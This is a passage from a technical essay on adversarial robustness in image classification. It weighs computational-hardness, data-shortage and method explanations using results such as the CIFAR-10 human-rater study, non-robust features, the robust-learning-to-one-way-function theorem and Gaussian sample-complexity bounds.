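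A wide separation between classes is also weak evidence that an efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier. In May 2018, Bubeck and colleagues asked how much robustness must be possible in principle to guarantee that an efficient algorithm can find even a slightly robust classifier. That November they published a task, based on a pseudorandom generator, on which efficient learners get no useful robustness even though the classes are maximally separated. The distance between classes in CIFAR-10 is therefore compatible with both easy and infeasible robust learning.

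### How robust are people?

People are the best evidence that a robust classifier can exist and run quickly. To measure how well people classify pictures attacked at the standard budget, Bartoldson and colleagues used the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, which can process images, sorted the attacked pictures into the ten classes and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then did the same with the original pictures.

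On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. The researchers assumed that all four would have been right about the 7,371 pictures that had not fooled the network. On that assumption, the human average over the whole test set is 90.46%, and GPT-4's score is 85.31%. The attack caused much of the human error, since each person did at least 21% worse on the attacked pictures than on the originals. But the people averaged below 90% even on the originals, so some of these pictures were hard to recognise before the attack.

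Changes of eight levels can alter what a picture shows because an attack makes the change that works best against the network. Against an ordinary network, faint patterns that people overlook are enough. A robust network responds little to such patterns, so the attack has to alter the shapes and shading the network uses, many of which people use too. In a picture of only 32 by 32 pixels, this can blur an animal's outline or suggest a different one. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments on larger pictures, in which attacks on robust networks also fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

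The researchers counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, and the others showed no clear object. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. Part of the human increase is automatic, because the rule removes pictures that raters got wrong.

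The 90% estimate comes from three raters on the research team, and a larger group might do better or worse. It also assumes that people would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 pictures, which raises the figure. More importantly, AutoAttack altered the pictures to fool a network, and Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their numbers do not measure how people would do under a direct attack. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement, so the human equivalent of the network's robust accuracy is unknown and is probably lower than 90%.

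The class distances allow perfect robust accuracy at this budget, while the human study puts the limit near 90%, because the two use different standards. The benchmark counts only the original label as correct, whatever the altered picture looks like. A classifier that had stored every test picture could score 100% by returning the original label for anything within eight levels of a stored picture, even if an altered horse no longer looked like a horse. A classifier that agreed with people would be marked wrong on roughly a tenth of the pictures.

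The hardness explanation needs a fast, robust classifier to exist only for most photographs, and human vision makes it very likely that one does. But human vision gives little evidence about how hard such a classifier is to learn, because people have years of experience seeing moving, three-dimensional objects and a visual system shaped by evolution, while the standard CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 small pictures. People could be robust whether the obstacle for networks is data, computation or method.

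### Non-robust features as a brittle signal

In the artificial tasks, the designer adds a coordinate that gives away the label. Photographs have no such coordinate, but many faint patterns in them could also give away the label. Such a pattern is called a non-robust feature if it predicts the label well but a small perturbation can reverse it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether photographs contain these features.

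In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. started with an ordinary network and the CIFAR-10 training pictures. For each picture, they chose a new class at random, changed the picture slightly until the network gave that class as its answer, and stored the altered picture under the new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat", so to a person the training set seemed full of mistakes. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

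The new network got about 63% of real photographs right, compared with 95% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The visible content of its training pictures had almost no connection with their labels, so the network must have learned mostly from the small changes. Those changes contained patterns that real cats also have, since quirks of the first network would have been useless on real photographs.

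With random labels, the attack might still have added a faint but genuine trace of a cat. A stricter version gave every class the label of the next one in the list, so all dogs had the same wrong label. Anything a network learned from the visible dog would then lead it to the wrong answer on real photographs. Its accuracy on those photographs was still about 44%, far above chance.

Ilyas and colleagues also used an adversarially trained network to make new versions of the training pictures that kept, as far as possible, only the features that this network used. Ordinary training on these pictures, without any attacks, produced a network with some robustness. An ordinary network's vulnerability thus depends partly on the patterns in its training data, as well as on its design and training procedure.

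Photographs therefore meet the second condition. This does little to support the hardness explanation, though, because every rival explanation also predicts that networks use non-robust features. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that lowers the average loss, even one that an attacker can reverse. A network will rely on non-robust features if robust ones take more examples to learn than it has, if robust ones are learnable but ordinary training does not favour them, or if no feasible algorithm can extract them. Even if no robust classifier existed, non-robust features would still be useful on unaltered pictures.

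If the small changes had carried no information about real photographs, the result would have counted against the hardness explanation, because ordinary accuracy would have rested on something other than a brittle signal, unlike in the artificial tasks. But a designer can add a coordinate that reveals the label to any task, easy or hard, so finding a brittle signal does not show what remains once an attacker has removed it.

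### Above chance under attack

The third condition concerns the accuracy that remains under attack, and here photographs clearly differ from the artificial tasks. In the tasks of Degwekar and colleagues, an efficient learner under attack does only negligibly better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, while adversarial training reaches 74% under attack at the standard perturbation budget. The network Mądry's group trained in 2017 already reached more than 40%.

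These results refute total hardness for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because the photographs contain a signal that survives the attack and that gradient descent can extract. They also show that infeasibility doesn't explain why an ordinary network has a robust accuracy near 0%. Training on attacked pictures, with more data and larger networks, recovers most of the lost accuracy, so for those pictures it was feasible to learn a robust classifier that ordinary training did not find.

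The remaining error could still be hard to remove. For example, a task could have two equally common classes, with 80% of the inputs carrying a plain mark of their class that no allowed change can erase. The other 20% carry only the encoded pseudorandom function and the label bit. Any efficient learner can find the mark, but on the other inputs it can only guess once the attacker has overwritten the label bit. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 90% (80% plus half of 20%), while someone with the secret key would reach 100%. A researcher who had only the learner's results would see a method that works well but stops improving at 90%.

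Photographs could be a mixture of this kind, in which some pictures can be classified robustly and others contain a robust signal that is computationally infeasible to extract. On the figures above, the second group could account for at most about 16 percentage points, the gap between the network's 74% and the human 90%. Bubeck and colleagues proposed in 2018 that computational limits might make adversarial examples unavoidable, when the best defence was below 50%. For photographs, their proposal could now explain only this remaining gap, which is much less than it was meant to explain.

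The mixture argument can be made about any error that remains in any task, so it shows only that the last 16 points might be infeasible. Evidence that they are would be some sign of hardness in those particular pictures, such as a robust signal that people use and that no amount of training extracts.

The formal definitions also fit photographs badly. Degwekar and colleagues count a classifier as robust only if it is right about at least 99% of inputs under every allowed change. If people agree with the labels of only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, no classifier that judges as people do can meet that standard at 8/255, and the task falls under case 1. The interesting question is whether a classifier can reach robust accuracy in the 80s, which the theorems do not address.

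### The charge that the tasks are contrived

The most common objection to the hardness results is that natural images do not contain pseudorandom functions or error-correcting codes. Bubeck and colleagues themselves wrote that the most important question for their thesis was whether anyone could prove similar hardness for natural distributions. They considered this question particularly challenging because the concept of a natural distribution is "fuzzy". Researchers do not agree, for example, on what a natural distribution of images should look like.

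The question is hard to answer partly because the theorems are about families of tasks, with one task for each possible secret. In the version that uses a pseudorandom generator, any efficient learner must fail on some task in the family. No single task can be hard in this way, because a program with the solution built in would solve it without looking at any data. To ask whether photographs are hard to learn robustly, we therefore need to choose a family of tasks that includes them, such as all the ways pictures could have depended on their subjects. The problem can go from easy to hard as the chosen family gets broader.

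A similar question came up earlier about ordinary learning. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, starts from the fact that learning even a two-layer network is computationally hard in the worst case, although people routinely train much deeper ones. The hardness proofs use carefully crafted data, so natural data might be easy. Shamir investigated whether the inputs or the rule that assigns the answers would have to be natural for learning to be easy.

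He found that neither a simple rule nor well-behaved inputs are enough on their own to make learning easy. In one result, the rule is a simple small network, possibly with random parameters. Under a standard hardness assumption, for any such rule there are inputs on which a broad class of algorithms fails. The class includes gradient descent preceded by whitening, a common step that rescales the data so that all directions vary equally. In the other result, the inputs are as well behaved as Gaussian noise, and the rule is a periodic function that varies like a wave along a single hidden direction. The gradient then contains virtually no information about that direction almost everywhere, so it can't guide gradient descent. This second result needs no hardness assumption.

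A sceptic of the hardness explanation can cite this work as confirmation that a hardness proof on crafted data is a poor guide to practice, since networks learn many real tasks that no theorem guarantees they can learn. A defender can cite the periodic functions, which show that a task can be hard even when its inputs look ordinary. These functions also resemble the hidden-subspace task, where the two classes alternate along each secret direction.

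The precedent from ordinary learning is weaker evidence about robust learning, however. Networks reached high accuracy on the ordinary learning tasks people cared about, so the crafted examples of hard tasks turned out not to matter there. Robust learning has not had comparable success. After years of work, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74% at a small perturbation budget, so we cannot yet dismiss the crafted examples on the same grounds.

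Another reply is that the hard tasks need not resemble natural images to matter. Even an artificial counterexample refutes the general principle, which one might have assumed before 2018, that some efficient algorithm will find a robust classifier whenever one exists and a modest amount of data determines it. Anyone who claims that photographs are easy to learn robustly therefore has to point to some property of photographs. But this reply doesn't support the claim that hardness explains the vulnerability of real networks. That claim depends on how common hard tasks are, which a counterexample doesn't show.

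Degwekar and colleagues argue that one of their tasks, telling noisy codewords from random strings, is natural, though they concede that naturalness is subjective. People studied the problem long before anyone linked it to robust classification, and it arises in other contexts, so theorists did not invent it to study robust classification.

The hardness argument is less persuasive for photographs. A few random flips destroy the easy signal in the noisy-codeword task, but a little random noise in a photograph barely changes an ordinary network's answer. It takes a carefully chosen change to fool the network.

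## Would such hardness in natural data give us new cryptography?

It is difficult to check directly whether photographs contain a robust signal that is infeasible to extract, but Degwekar and colleagues offer an indirect reason to doubt it. Most of the tasks known to be hard to learn robustly are built from cryptographic tools, such as the pseudorandom generator that Bubeck and colleagues used. Degwekar and colleagues proved a converse: under certain conditions, anyone who has a task that is hard to learn robustly can use it to build a one-way function. They call this a "win-win" result, because either an efficient algorithm finds a robust classifier or cryptographers gain a new tool. They doubt that photographs contain cryptography, so they see the result as grounds for optimism about robust image classifiers.

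### From a hard task to a one-way function

The theorem concerns a task with two equally common classes and makes two assumptions about it:

1. Some classifier is right about at least 90% of the inputs in each class, whatever an attacker does within the budget.
2. There is one efficient attack program, the same for every classifier, and no efficiently learned classifier is right about more than 60% of the inputs that this program has altered.

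The proof starts by running the attack program on examples of each class, which gives two new distributions, the attacked examples of class 0 and those of class 1. In the pseudorandom-function task, for instance, both distributions consist of encoded strings with the label bit set to 0.

These two distributions are statistically far apart. The statistical distance between two distributions is the largest difference in how often any yes-or-no test, however slow, outputs "yes" on each. The robust classifier is one such test. It outputs "class 1" for at least 90% of the attacked class 1 examples and at most 10% of the attacked class 0 examples, so the distance is at least 0.8. This step uses only the first assumption, and the classifier may be arbitrarily slow.

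Yet no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two distributions well. An efficient test whose "yes" rates on the two distributions differ by g would be a classifier with accuracy 1/2 + g/2. The second assumption limits that accuracy to 60%, so g is at most 0.2. This step requires the attack program to alter inputs in the same way for every classifier. Otherwise, there would be no fixed pair of distributions to compare.

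The last step turns the pair into a function that takes a class, 0 or 1, and a string of random numbers. The function uses the random numbers to draw an example of that class, runs the attack on it and outputs the altered example, all of which is easy to compute. To see that some one-way function must exist, suppose that none did. Then an efficient program could take any output of this function and return an input chosen almost uniformly at random from all the inputs that produce it. (*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) uses this standard consequence in a closely related proof.) The class in the returned input is a guess at the class of the altered example. If that example is three times as likely to come from class 1 as from class 0, the guess is "class 1" about three-quarters of the time.

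If p is the probability that an altered example belongs to class 1, the guess is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². For two distributions at a distance of 0.8, the average over all examples is at least

(1 + 0.8²) / 2 = 0.82

The program would therefore be an efficient classifier with about 82% accuracy, but the second assumption allows at most 60%. So one-way functions exist.

By the same calculation, one-way functions follow whenever (2A − 1)² > 2B − 1, where A is the best possible robust accuracy and B is the most that efficient learners can reach. This can hold even when learners do much better than chance. The earlier mixture example, in which the keyholder reaches 100% and a learner at most 90%, satisfies it, since 1 > 0.8. The CIFAR-10 figures of about 90% for people and 74% for the best network would also satisfy it if they came from a two-class task (0.64 > 0.48). The theorem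 is therefore relevant to the remaining 16-point gap on CIFAR-10, even though total hardness is already ruled out.

The theorem also requires that a program can generate the examples efficiently, because the one-way function has to draw its own examples. The task built on an average-case hard function shows why this condition is needed. It meets the theorem's other two assumptions, and its hardness is proven outright. If the theorem covered this task, one-way functions would certainly exist, and it would follow that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. The theorem doesn't cover the task because the designer cannot generate its data efficiently.

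To build cryptography from photographs, we would need a generative model or a simulation of light and objects to replace the camera. Even then, hardness is defined for a task drawn at random from a family, and there is only one world to photograph. Theorists met the same difficulty in ordinary learning. According to *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016), earlier researchers derived pseudorandom generators from hard learning problems by assuming a hard distribution over the functions to be learned. It was much less clear what follows if each efficient learner merely fails on some function. The paper proves a general equivalence between hard learning and pseudorandom functions, but for whole classes of circuits, not for a single task such as recognising horses.

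### How surprising would it be?

One-way functions are enough for encryption between two people who share a secret key. Public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the keyholder can read it, seems to need more. Degwekar and colleagues sketch how a hard task might make public-key encryption possible. To send a 0 or 1, the sender draws an example from the corresponding class, runs the attack on it and sends the result. The receiver recovers the bit with the robust classifier.

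Turning such hardness into new cryptography requires that senders can make fresh examples, which is possible in the parity-check task but not in the pseudorandom-function task. The hardness proof for the parity-check task is the same as the security proof of a public-key scheme that Michael Alekhnovich published in 2003. The receiver must also be able to create a task together with its robust classifier, which may be impossible for naturally occurring tasks. For photographs, an image generator might provide the fresh examples, but the only very robust classifier we know of is human vision, which attackers also have.

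Degwekar and colleagues write that they would find it "very surprising" if natural classification tasks, such as those on images, gave rise to public-key cryptography or even one-way functions. They therefore suggest that whenever a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient algorithm can find one, but that researchers have not yet discovered the right algorithm. This is case 5, the method explanation. They present it only as a possible interpretation and acknowledge that it is optimistic.

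The theorem concludes that one-way functions exist, which most cryptographers already believe, so the argument is not a proof by contradiction, though it looks like one. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) notes that candidates include multiplying large primes, where inverting means factoring, and functions based on discrete logarithm and lattice problems. Finding a one-way function in photographs would be surprising. A program that takes a picture of a horse or a truck and shifts each colour value by a few levels would hide one bit (horse or truck) from every efficient algorithm, while a person could still read it at a glance.

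Goldberg and colleagues describe a related 1993 argument about ordinary learning, by Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton. If some efficiently generated family of target functions and inputs has labels that no efficient learner can predict even slightly better than chance, then one-way functions exist, whether or not there is an attacker. *Hardness of Quantum Distribution Learning and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) goes further for a different kind of learning, with a proof that one-way functions exist exactly when some efficiently generated family of distributions is hard, on average, to imitate from samples.

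The optimistic reading therefore depends on a broader expectation that nature doesn't produce patterns that are easy to generate but infeasible to learn. The success of ordinary machine learning on images and speech supports this, though only for patterns that people have tried to learn. That success is also compatible with secure cryptography because, as Goldberg and colleagues point out, practical learning algorithms do well without any known ability to learn arbitrary circuits, which would break cryptography.

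There is also some evidence that natural problems can be cryptographic. The 2020 paper on Kolmogorov complexity proved that one-way functions exist exactly when a certain compression problem is mildly hard on average. The problem is to find the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit. It is natural in a mathematical sense, since its definition involves no primes or secret keys, but that tells us little about photographs of horses and trucks. I think it is reasonable to doubt that photographs hide a cryptographic secret because it would be surprising if they did. But that surprise reflects a prior belief, and someone with different intuitions could accept the theorem without sharing the optimism.

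### Attacks that depend on the classifier

The largest gap between the theorem and real networks is that the theorem requires one attack program for all classifiers, whereas the attacks in AutoAttack all use access to the network they target. Degwekar and colleagues say they do not know whether one-way functions follow if the attacker has such access.

An argument from game theory gives a partial result. For any time limit T, a single attack program defeats every classifier running within T, but the program's own running time may be some polynomial in T. If T is n³ and the attack takes n⁶ steps, the resulting function would take more than n⁶ steps to compute, but its hardness would hold only against algorithms that take up to n³ steps. Someone with enough time to compute the function might also have enough time to invert it. This falls short of a one-way function, which must have a fixed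 polynomial running time and be hard to invert for algorithms with any polynomial running time.

As far as anyone has proved, real networks could therefore be vulnerable for computational reasons without giving us any cryptography. The argument from surprise would then not apply. Computational limits can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses digital signatures to build a task in which adversarial examples exist but efficient attackers cannot find them.

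Suppose someone found a fixed attack of the kind the theorem requires. It would alter photographs within the budget so that people still recognised them, but every network trained on the altered pictures with their original labels did badly. Together with an image generator, this attack would be a candidate one-way function, and cryptographers know how to build pseudorandom functions and shared-key encryption from one-way functions. Confidence in the candidate would come from years of failed attempts to break it, as confidence in the hardness of factoring does. A network that classified the altered pictures correctly would break the candidate and defend against the attack.

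Such an attack seems unlikely to exist for CIFAR-10 at the standard budget. A fixed attack that ignores the network should usually do less damage than AutoAttack, so the best network would probably keep at least the 74% accuracy it has under AutoAttack. A hard remainder is still possible, but it would probably be small.

No one is likely to prove soon that photographs are hard in the theorem's sense. If a program could generate the photographs, the proof would also show that one-way functions exist, and hence that P ≠ NP. Evidence for this kind of hardness will have to be empirical or depend on an unproven assumption.

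### Hardness that falls short of cryptography

The security of a one-way function is defined for inputs of growing length, but CIFAR-10 images are all the same size. One could restate the theorem with fixed limits, for example with an attack that takes one second and a classification problem that no program can solve within a year. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result with fixed limits on the size of the circuits that attacker and defender may use.

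Głuch and colleagues define a transferable attack as one that produces inputs the defender cannot distinguish from ordinary data, but on which every classifier within the defender's limits makes too many errors. These inputs do not have to be small changes to a given input. They proved that any task with such an attack yields a pair of distributions that are statistically far apart but that circuits of a fixed size cannot distinguish. They warn that this may not yield a pseudorandom generator, because sampling from the pair requires access to the task itself. The same problem arises with photographs, since having a supply of real pictures does not give us a program that generates them.

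They also proved that every learnable task has at least one of three things: a transferable attack, a defence, or a watermark, meaning a hidden behaviour that a classifier's owner can check and others cannot remove. A defence here may refuse suspicious inputs instead of classifying them. A task with no defence may therefore have a watermark rather than lead to cryptography, so the choice is less stark than in the win-win theorem.

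Their example of a transferable attack shows how a modest difference in computation can matter. Points lie on a circle, and a hidden line through the centre divides them into two classes. Half of the examples appear openly and half under an encryption that allows computing on encrypted data. The attacker studies about 1/ε open examples to locate the border approximately, where ε is the permitted error rate, not the perturbation budget. It then picks a point very close to the border and sends it encrypted, so the defender cannot see that the point is difficult. To classify it reliably, the defender would need to know the border much more precisely, which takes on the order of 1/ε² steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs about a thousand steps and the defender about a million.

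The quadratic relation also appears in their general rule: if an attacker can perform T operations, a defender who can perform about T² can build a defence whenever one exists under their assumptions. A theorist would call this defence efficient. But on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, an attack of 10¹² operations takes a hundredth of a second, while a defence of 10²⁴ operations takes more than 300 years. Robust learning could therefore be impractical and still count as easy in the win-win theorem, which excludes only slowdowns greater than any polynomial.

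The theorem also lets learners collect any polynomial number of examples, whereas real training sets are limited. When data are scarce, learning can be computationally infeasible even when no cryptography is involved. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a task based on satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Every useful example contains the same formula, and the example's label reveals one bit of an encoded solution. A learner with unlimited time needs only a constant number of examples, because it can solve the formula itself. An efficient learner cannot solve the formula, but with enough examples it can read most of the solution from the labels.

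For a formula with n variables, a number of examples proportional to n is enough for fast learning. If satisfiability takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, a learner whose number of examples is only a small fixed fraction of n needs exponential time, so a constant-factor increase in data makes an infeasible problem easy. Blanc and colleagues explain that it is much harder to use NP-hardness to show that learning stays hard however much data is available. Earlier researchers found that the usual kinds of proof would have consequences that most theorists consider implausible.

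Their task is ordinary learning with no attacker, but robust learning could behave the same way. A network trained on 50,000 photographs might then face a computational obstacle that disappears with more photographs. In that case, the hardness explanation and the data explanation would both be partly right. Nobody has shown that NP-hardness of this kind leads to one-way functions.

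## Why might a shortage of data be the cause?

The hardness results concern learners that have plenty of examples but too little computing time, while the data explanation concerns learners that have too few examples, however much computing time they have. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which a learner needs only one example for ordinary accuracy but many more for robustness, even with unlimited computing time.

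### One example for accuracy, more for robustness

Their task has two equally common classes of points in d dimensions, +1 and −1. Class +1 is centred at θ, a list of d numbers, each about 1 in size, and class −1 is centred at −θ. Each point is the centre of its class plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The learner does not know θ.

For example, suppose d is 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, each number in θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 4. A single coordinate is then weak evidence of the point's class, because its sign matches that of the same coordinate of the class's centre only about 60% of the time.

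Suppose the learner gets one labelled example. Multiplying the example by its label gives a noisy copy of θ, which we can call w. The learner then classifies a new point x by the sign of the score

w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

If x belongs to class +1, both w and x contain θ, which contributes θ₁² + θ₂² + … = 3,072 to the score. The rest is noise, mostly from 3,072 products of two noise values, each about σ² = 16 in size. These products are positive as often as negative, so they largely cancel. Their sum is typically about 16 × √3,072, or 890. With the smaller noise terms included, the score averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 940, so it has the wrong sign for about one point in 1,800. In general, the signal is d and the noise is about σ²√d, so one example is enough as long as σ² stays below a fixed fraction of √d.

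Now suppose an attacker can change every coordinate of x by up to ε = 0.5. The most damaging change moves each coordinate against the sign of the corresponding number in w, which lowers the score by 0.5 × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …). For a classifier with w = θ, this drop would be 1,536, or half the signal, and the classifier would still almost never be wrong. A robust classifier therefore exists. But the numbers in the learner's w are mostly noise and average about 3.3 in size, so the attack lowers its score by about 5,050. This is far more than the signal, so the attack succeeds on about 98% of new points. The noise in w did little harm on unaltered points because its effects cancelled out, but an attacker can make them add up by pushing every coordinate in the harmful direction at once.

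Averaging n examples divides the noise in w by √n. The attack still succeeds on about 81% of new points with two examples, 26% with four, and 0.2% with ten. To resist the attack, the learner has to reduce the noise per coordinate, σ/√n, to about 1/ε, which takes on the order of ε²σ² examples. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy as long as σ² is at most a fixed fraction of √d, so the number needed for robustness can grow like ε²√d.

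Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learner can do much better than this averaging method. After n examples, the coordinates of the best possible estimate of θ have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small while n is much smaller than σ². If no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from every class +1 point and add it to every class −1 point. The two classes then look identical based on the training data, so the learner can only guess. The same change to each class works against every learner. This resembles the attack that overwrites the label bit in the cryptographic tasks, but here the training examples don't contain enough information about θ.

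In the formal version, σ is a fixed multiple of d^(1/4) and the designer draws θ at random. For constants c and c′, the number n of examples needed for robustness then satisfies

c / log d ≤ n / (ε²√d) ≤ c′

The upper limit holds for budgets of up to a quarter of the typical size of a number in θ.

The theorem describes how the number of examples needed for robust learning grows with d, so the fact that √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions does not mean that robust learning takes 55 times as many examples. In the concrete case above, about ten were enough. Pictures of 128 by 128 pixels have 16 times as many dimensions as pictures of 32 by 32, so √d is four times as large and the averaging method needs about four times as many examples. The theorem's lower bound on the number of examples is much weaker at realistic sizes. With the paper's own constants, at σ = 4 and ε = 0.5, it rules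 out learning from only 0.06 of an example, which is no restriction. If σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), the theorem first rules out robust learning from a single example at about 2.7 million dimensions.

### When the gap closes

The need for extra data depends on how the data are distributed. Schmidt and colleagues showed this with a second task, the Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate is either −1 or +1. The two classes are assigned opposite corners of the cube. Each coordinate of a point matches its class's corner with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4) and d is the number of coordinates. For 3,072 coordinates and τ = 1/8, each coordinate matches 62.5% of the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy.

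A linear classifier, which adds up weighted coordinates as in the Gaussian task, again needs many more examples to be robust. However many it has, its robust error cannot be small once ε exceeds 3τ, or 0.375 here. Both problems disappear if the classifier first applies a nonlinear step that replaces every coordinate with its sign. An attacker who may shift each coordinate by up to 0.9 can turn +1 into 0.1, but not into a negative number, so taking signs restores the original point exactly. One example then gives a robust classifier for any ε below 1.

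Thresholding does not work in the Gaussian task, where coordinates can take any value and the lower limit on the number of examples covers nonlinear classifiers too. MNIST's handwritten digits are closer to the Bernoulli model, because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding step, the network needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. Even with ordinary training, it came close to the best published robustness at a perturbation budget of 0.1. The original network could have learned the same step, so the change only restricted the functions the network could compute. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference.

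How much data robust learning takes depends partly on whether the classifier has the right structure for the data, so the data and method explanations overlap. A learner with built-in knowledge of photographs might need far fewer examples than one that has to allow for every possible centre θ. Schmidt and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

The gap also closes when the noise is small. At σ = 0.1, one example of the Gaussian task gives each coordinate of θ to within about 0.1. Schmidt and colleagues' upper bound for the averaging method then guarantees at most 1% robust error from a single example, for perturbation budgets up to about 0.4. The classes are well separated at this noise level because points of the same class are close together compared with the distance between the two centres.

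Yang and colleagues measured a wide separation between individual CIFAR-10 pictures, but this is a weaker kind of separation, because the hard Gaussian case has it too. At σ = 4, two points of opposite classes almost always differ by more than 10 in at least one of the 3,072 coordinates, over twenty times the budget of 0.5. One training example is still far too few for robustness in that case, so the separation in CIFAR-10 does not rule out a need for more data.

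### The first experiments on photographs

To test whether real data behave like the Gaussian task, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on nested random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 images of house numbers from street photographs. They measured accuracy with and without attack, and reported the best result from any training setting at each subset size. On all three collections, networks needed significantly more examples to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on unaltered images. Only SVHN was large enough to show accuracy levelling off, and there ordinary accuracy stopped rising well before accuracy under attack did.

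Schmidt and colleagues also trained a large network on all of CIFAR-10. It reached about 87% accuracy on unaltered test pictures and 47% under attack, then the best published result, although it fitted the attacked training pictures almost perfectly. On MNIST, test accuracy under attack was around 90%, close to the accuracy on attacked training pictures. They suggested that CIFAR-10 might simply be too small to train a standard network robustly.

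These experiments measure how many examples adversarial training needs, which may be more than the sample complexity. The results fit the data explanation well, but another method might have reached 47% with fewer pictures, or more than 47% with the same 50,000.

### How few examples are enough in principle

Bubeck and colleagues argued in May 2018 that a shortage of data is probably not the cause. They proved that if a robust classifier exists within a known family, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the family's size.

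In the proof, the learner has a list F of candidate classifiers. For each candidate, it measures the share of training examples that an attacker could make the candidate get wrong, and it picks the candidate with the lowest share. This is called robust empirical risk minimisation. It can fail if a bad candidate does well on the training examples by luck.

In the simplest case, one candidate is never wrong under attack. A candidate is bad if its robust error is above 1%, so the probability that it classifies n random examples correctly under attack is below 0.99ⁿ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one bad candidate does this is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is below |F| × 0.99ⁿ for |F| candidates. For a million candidates, this falls below one third at about 1,500 examples. Doubling the number of candidates requires only about 69 more examples, since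 0.99⁶⁹ is about one half.

In the general version, the best candidate has a robust error of up to δ, and the learner accepts an error of δ + δ′. The number of examples it needs is then on the order of

((δ + δ′) / δ′²) × log |F|

With δ′ = 1%, the factor before the logarithm is 100 when the best candidate is perfect and 1,100 when it is wrong 10% of the time. The second case is closer to CIFAR-10, where people disagree with the labels of about a tenth of attacked pictures.

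The theorem assumes that the learner has a list containing a robust classifier for its task, and that the training examples are independent draws from the same source as the test points. The learner must also be able to compute exactly whether an attack on a candidate can succeed, and to try every candidate on the list. Nobody has such a list for photographs. To get closer to real data, Bubeck and colleagues extended the theorem to infinite families of tasks, in which one classifier can serve many similar tasks. They considered classes that a neural network could closely approximate by generating examples from random numbers. If the generator has m adjustable weights and ℓ layers, the number of training examples needed grows roughly like m × ℓ, times a logarithm. The resulting classifier withstands a slightly smaller budget than the best one.

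### Why the bound does not settle the matter

Bubeck and colleagues call a number of examples small if it is polynomial in the dimension, but such a number can exceed the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. A task with 3,072 unknown signs would naturally use a family of 2^3,072 classifiers. In the simplest case above, the bound for such a family is about 212,000 examples, roughly four times the size of that training set. For a generator with 10 million weights and 20 layers, m × ℓ is already 200 million.

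These are upper limits, so the number of pictures needed could be much lower. If a limit is above the number of available pictures, it does not show whether those pictures are enough.

The theorem is also compatible with the Gaussian task. Bubeck and colleagues note that this task is essentially a family of 2ᵈ distributions, so their method would solve it with a number of examples proportional to d. Robust learning actually needs about √d examples, while ordinary learning needs one. The theorem rules out an exponential need for data when the family is not too large, but it allows robust learning to need √d or even d times as many examples as ordinary learning. A gap of that size could be too small to matter to a theorist but large enough to explain why a network trained on 50,000 pictures is vulnerable.

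The other limitation is computing time. A learner that tries 2 to the power 3,072 candidates would never finish, and an efficient learner may need more examples than an exhaustive one. Blanc and colleagues show this for ordinary learning with a satisfiability task. So although no one has shown that photographs require an infeasible number of examples, the usual training sets may still be too small for the methods that people can run.

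### Do the extra examples need labels?

In 2019, several groups asked independently whether robust learning needs more labelled examples or just more examples. An attack on a point can succeed for two reasons. Either the classifier was already wrong about the unaltered point, or some allowed change alters its answer. The robust error is therefore at most the ordinary error plus the share of points at which the answer can change:

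robust error ≤ ordinary error + instability

Measuring instability takes no labels, because it only compares the classifier's answers with one another. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) bases its theory on this split between instability and ordinary error. Instability also accounts for most of the loss in practice. For example, most of the errors that the Mądry group's network made under attack were on pictures it had originally classified correctly.

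The Gaussian task shows how unlabelled examples can help. In self-training, the learner builds a rough classifier from its few labelled examples, uses it to assign pseudo-labels to many unlabelled ones, and averages those to get a better estimate of θ. When σ = 4, the classifier built from one labelled example mislabels only about one new point in 1,800, so ten unlabelled points are practically as good as ten labelled ones.

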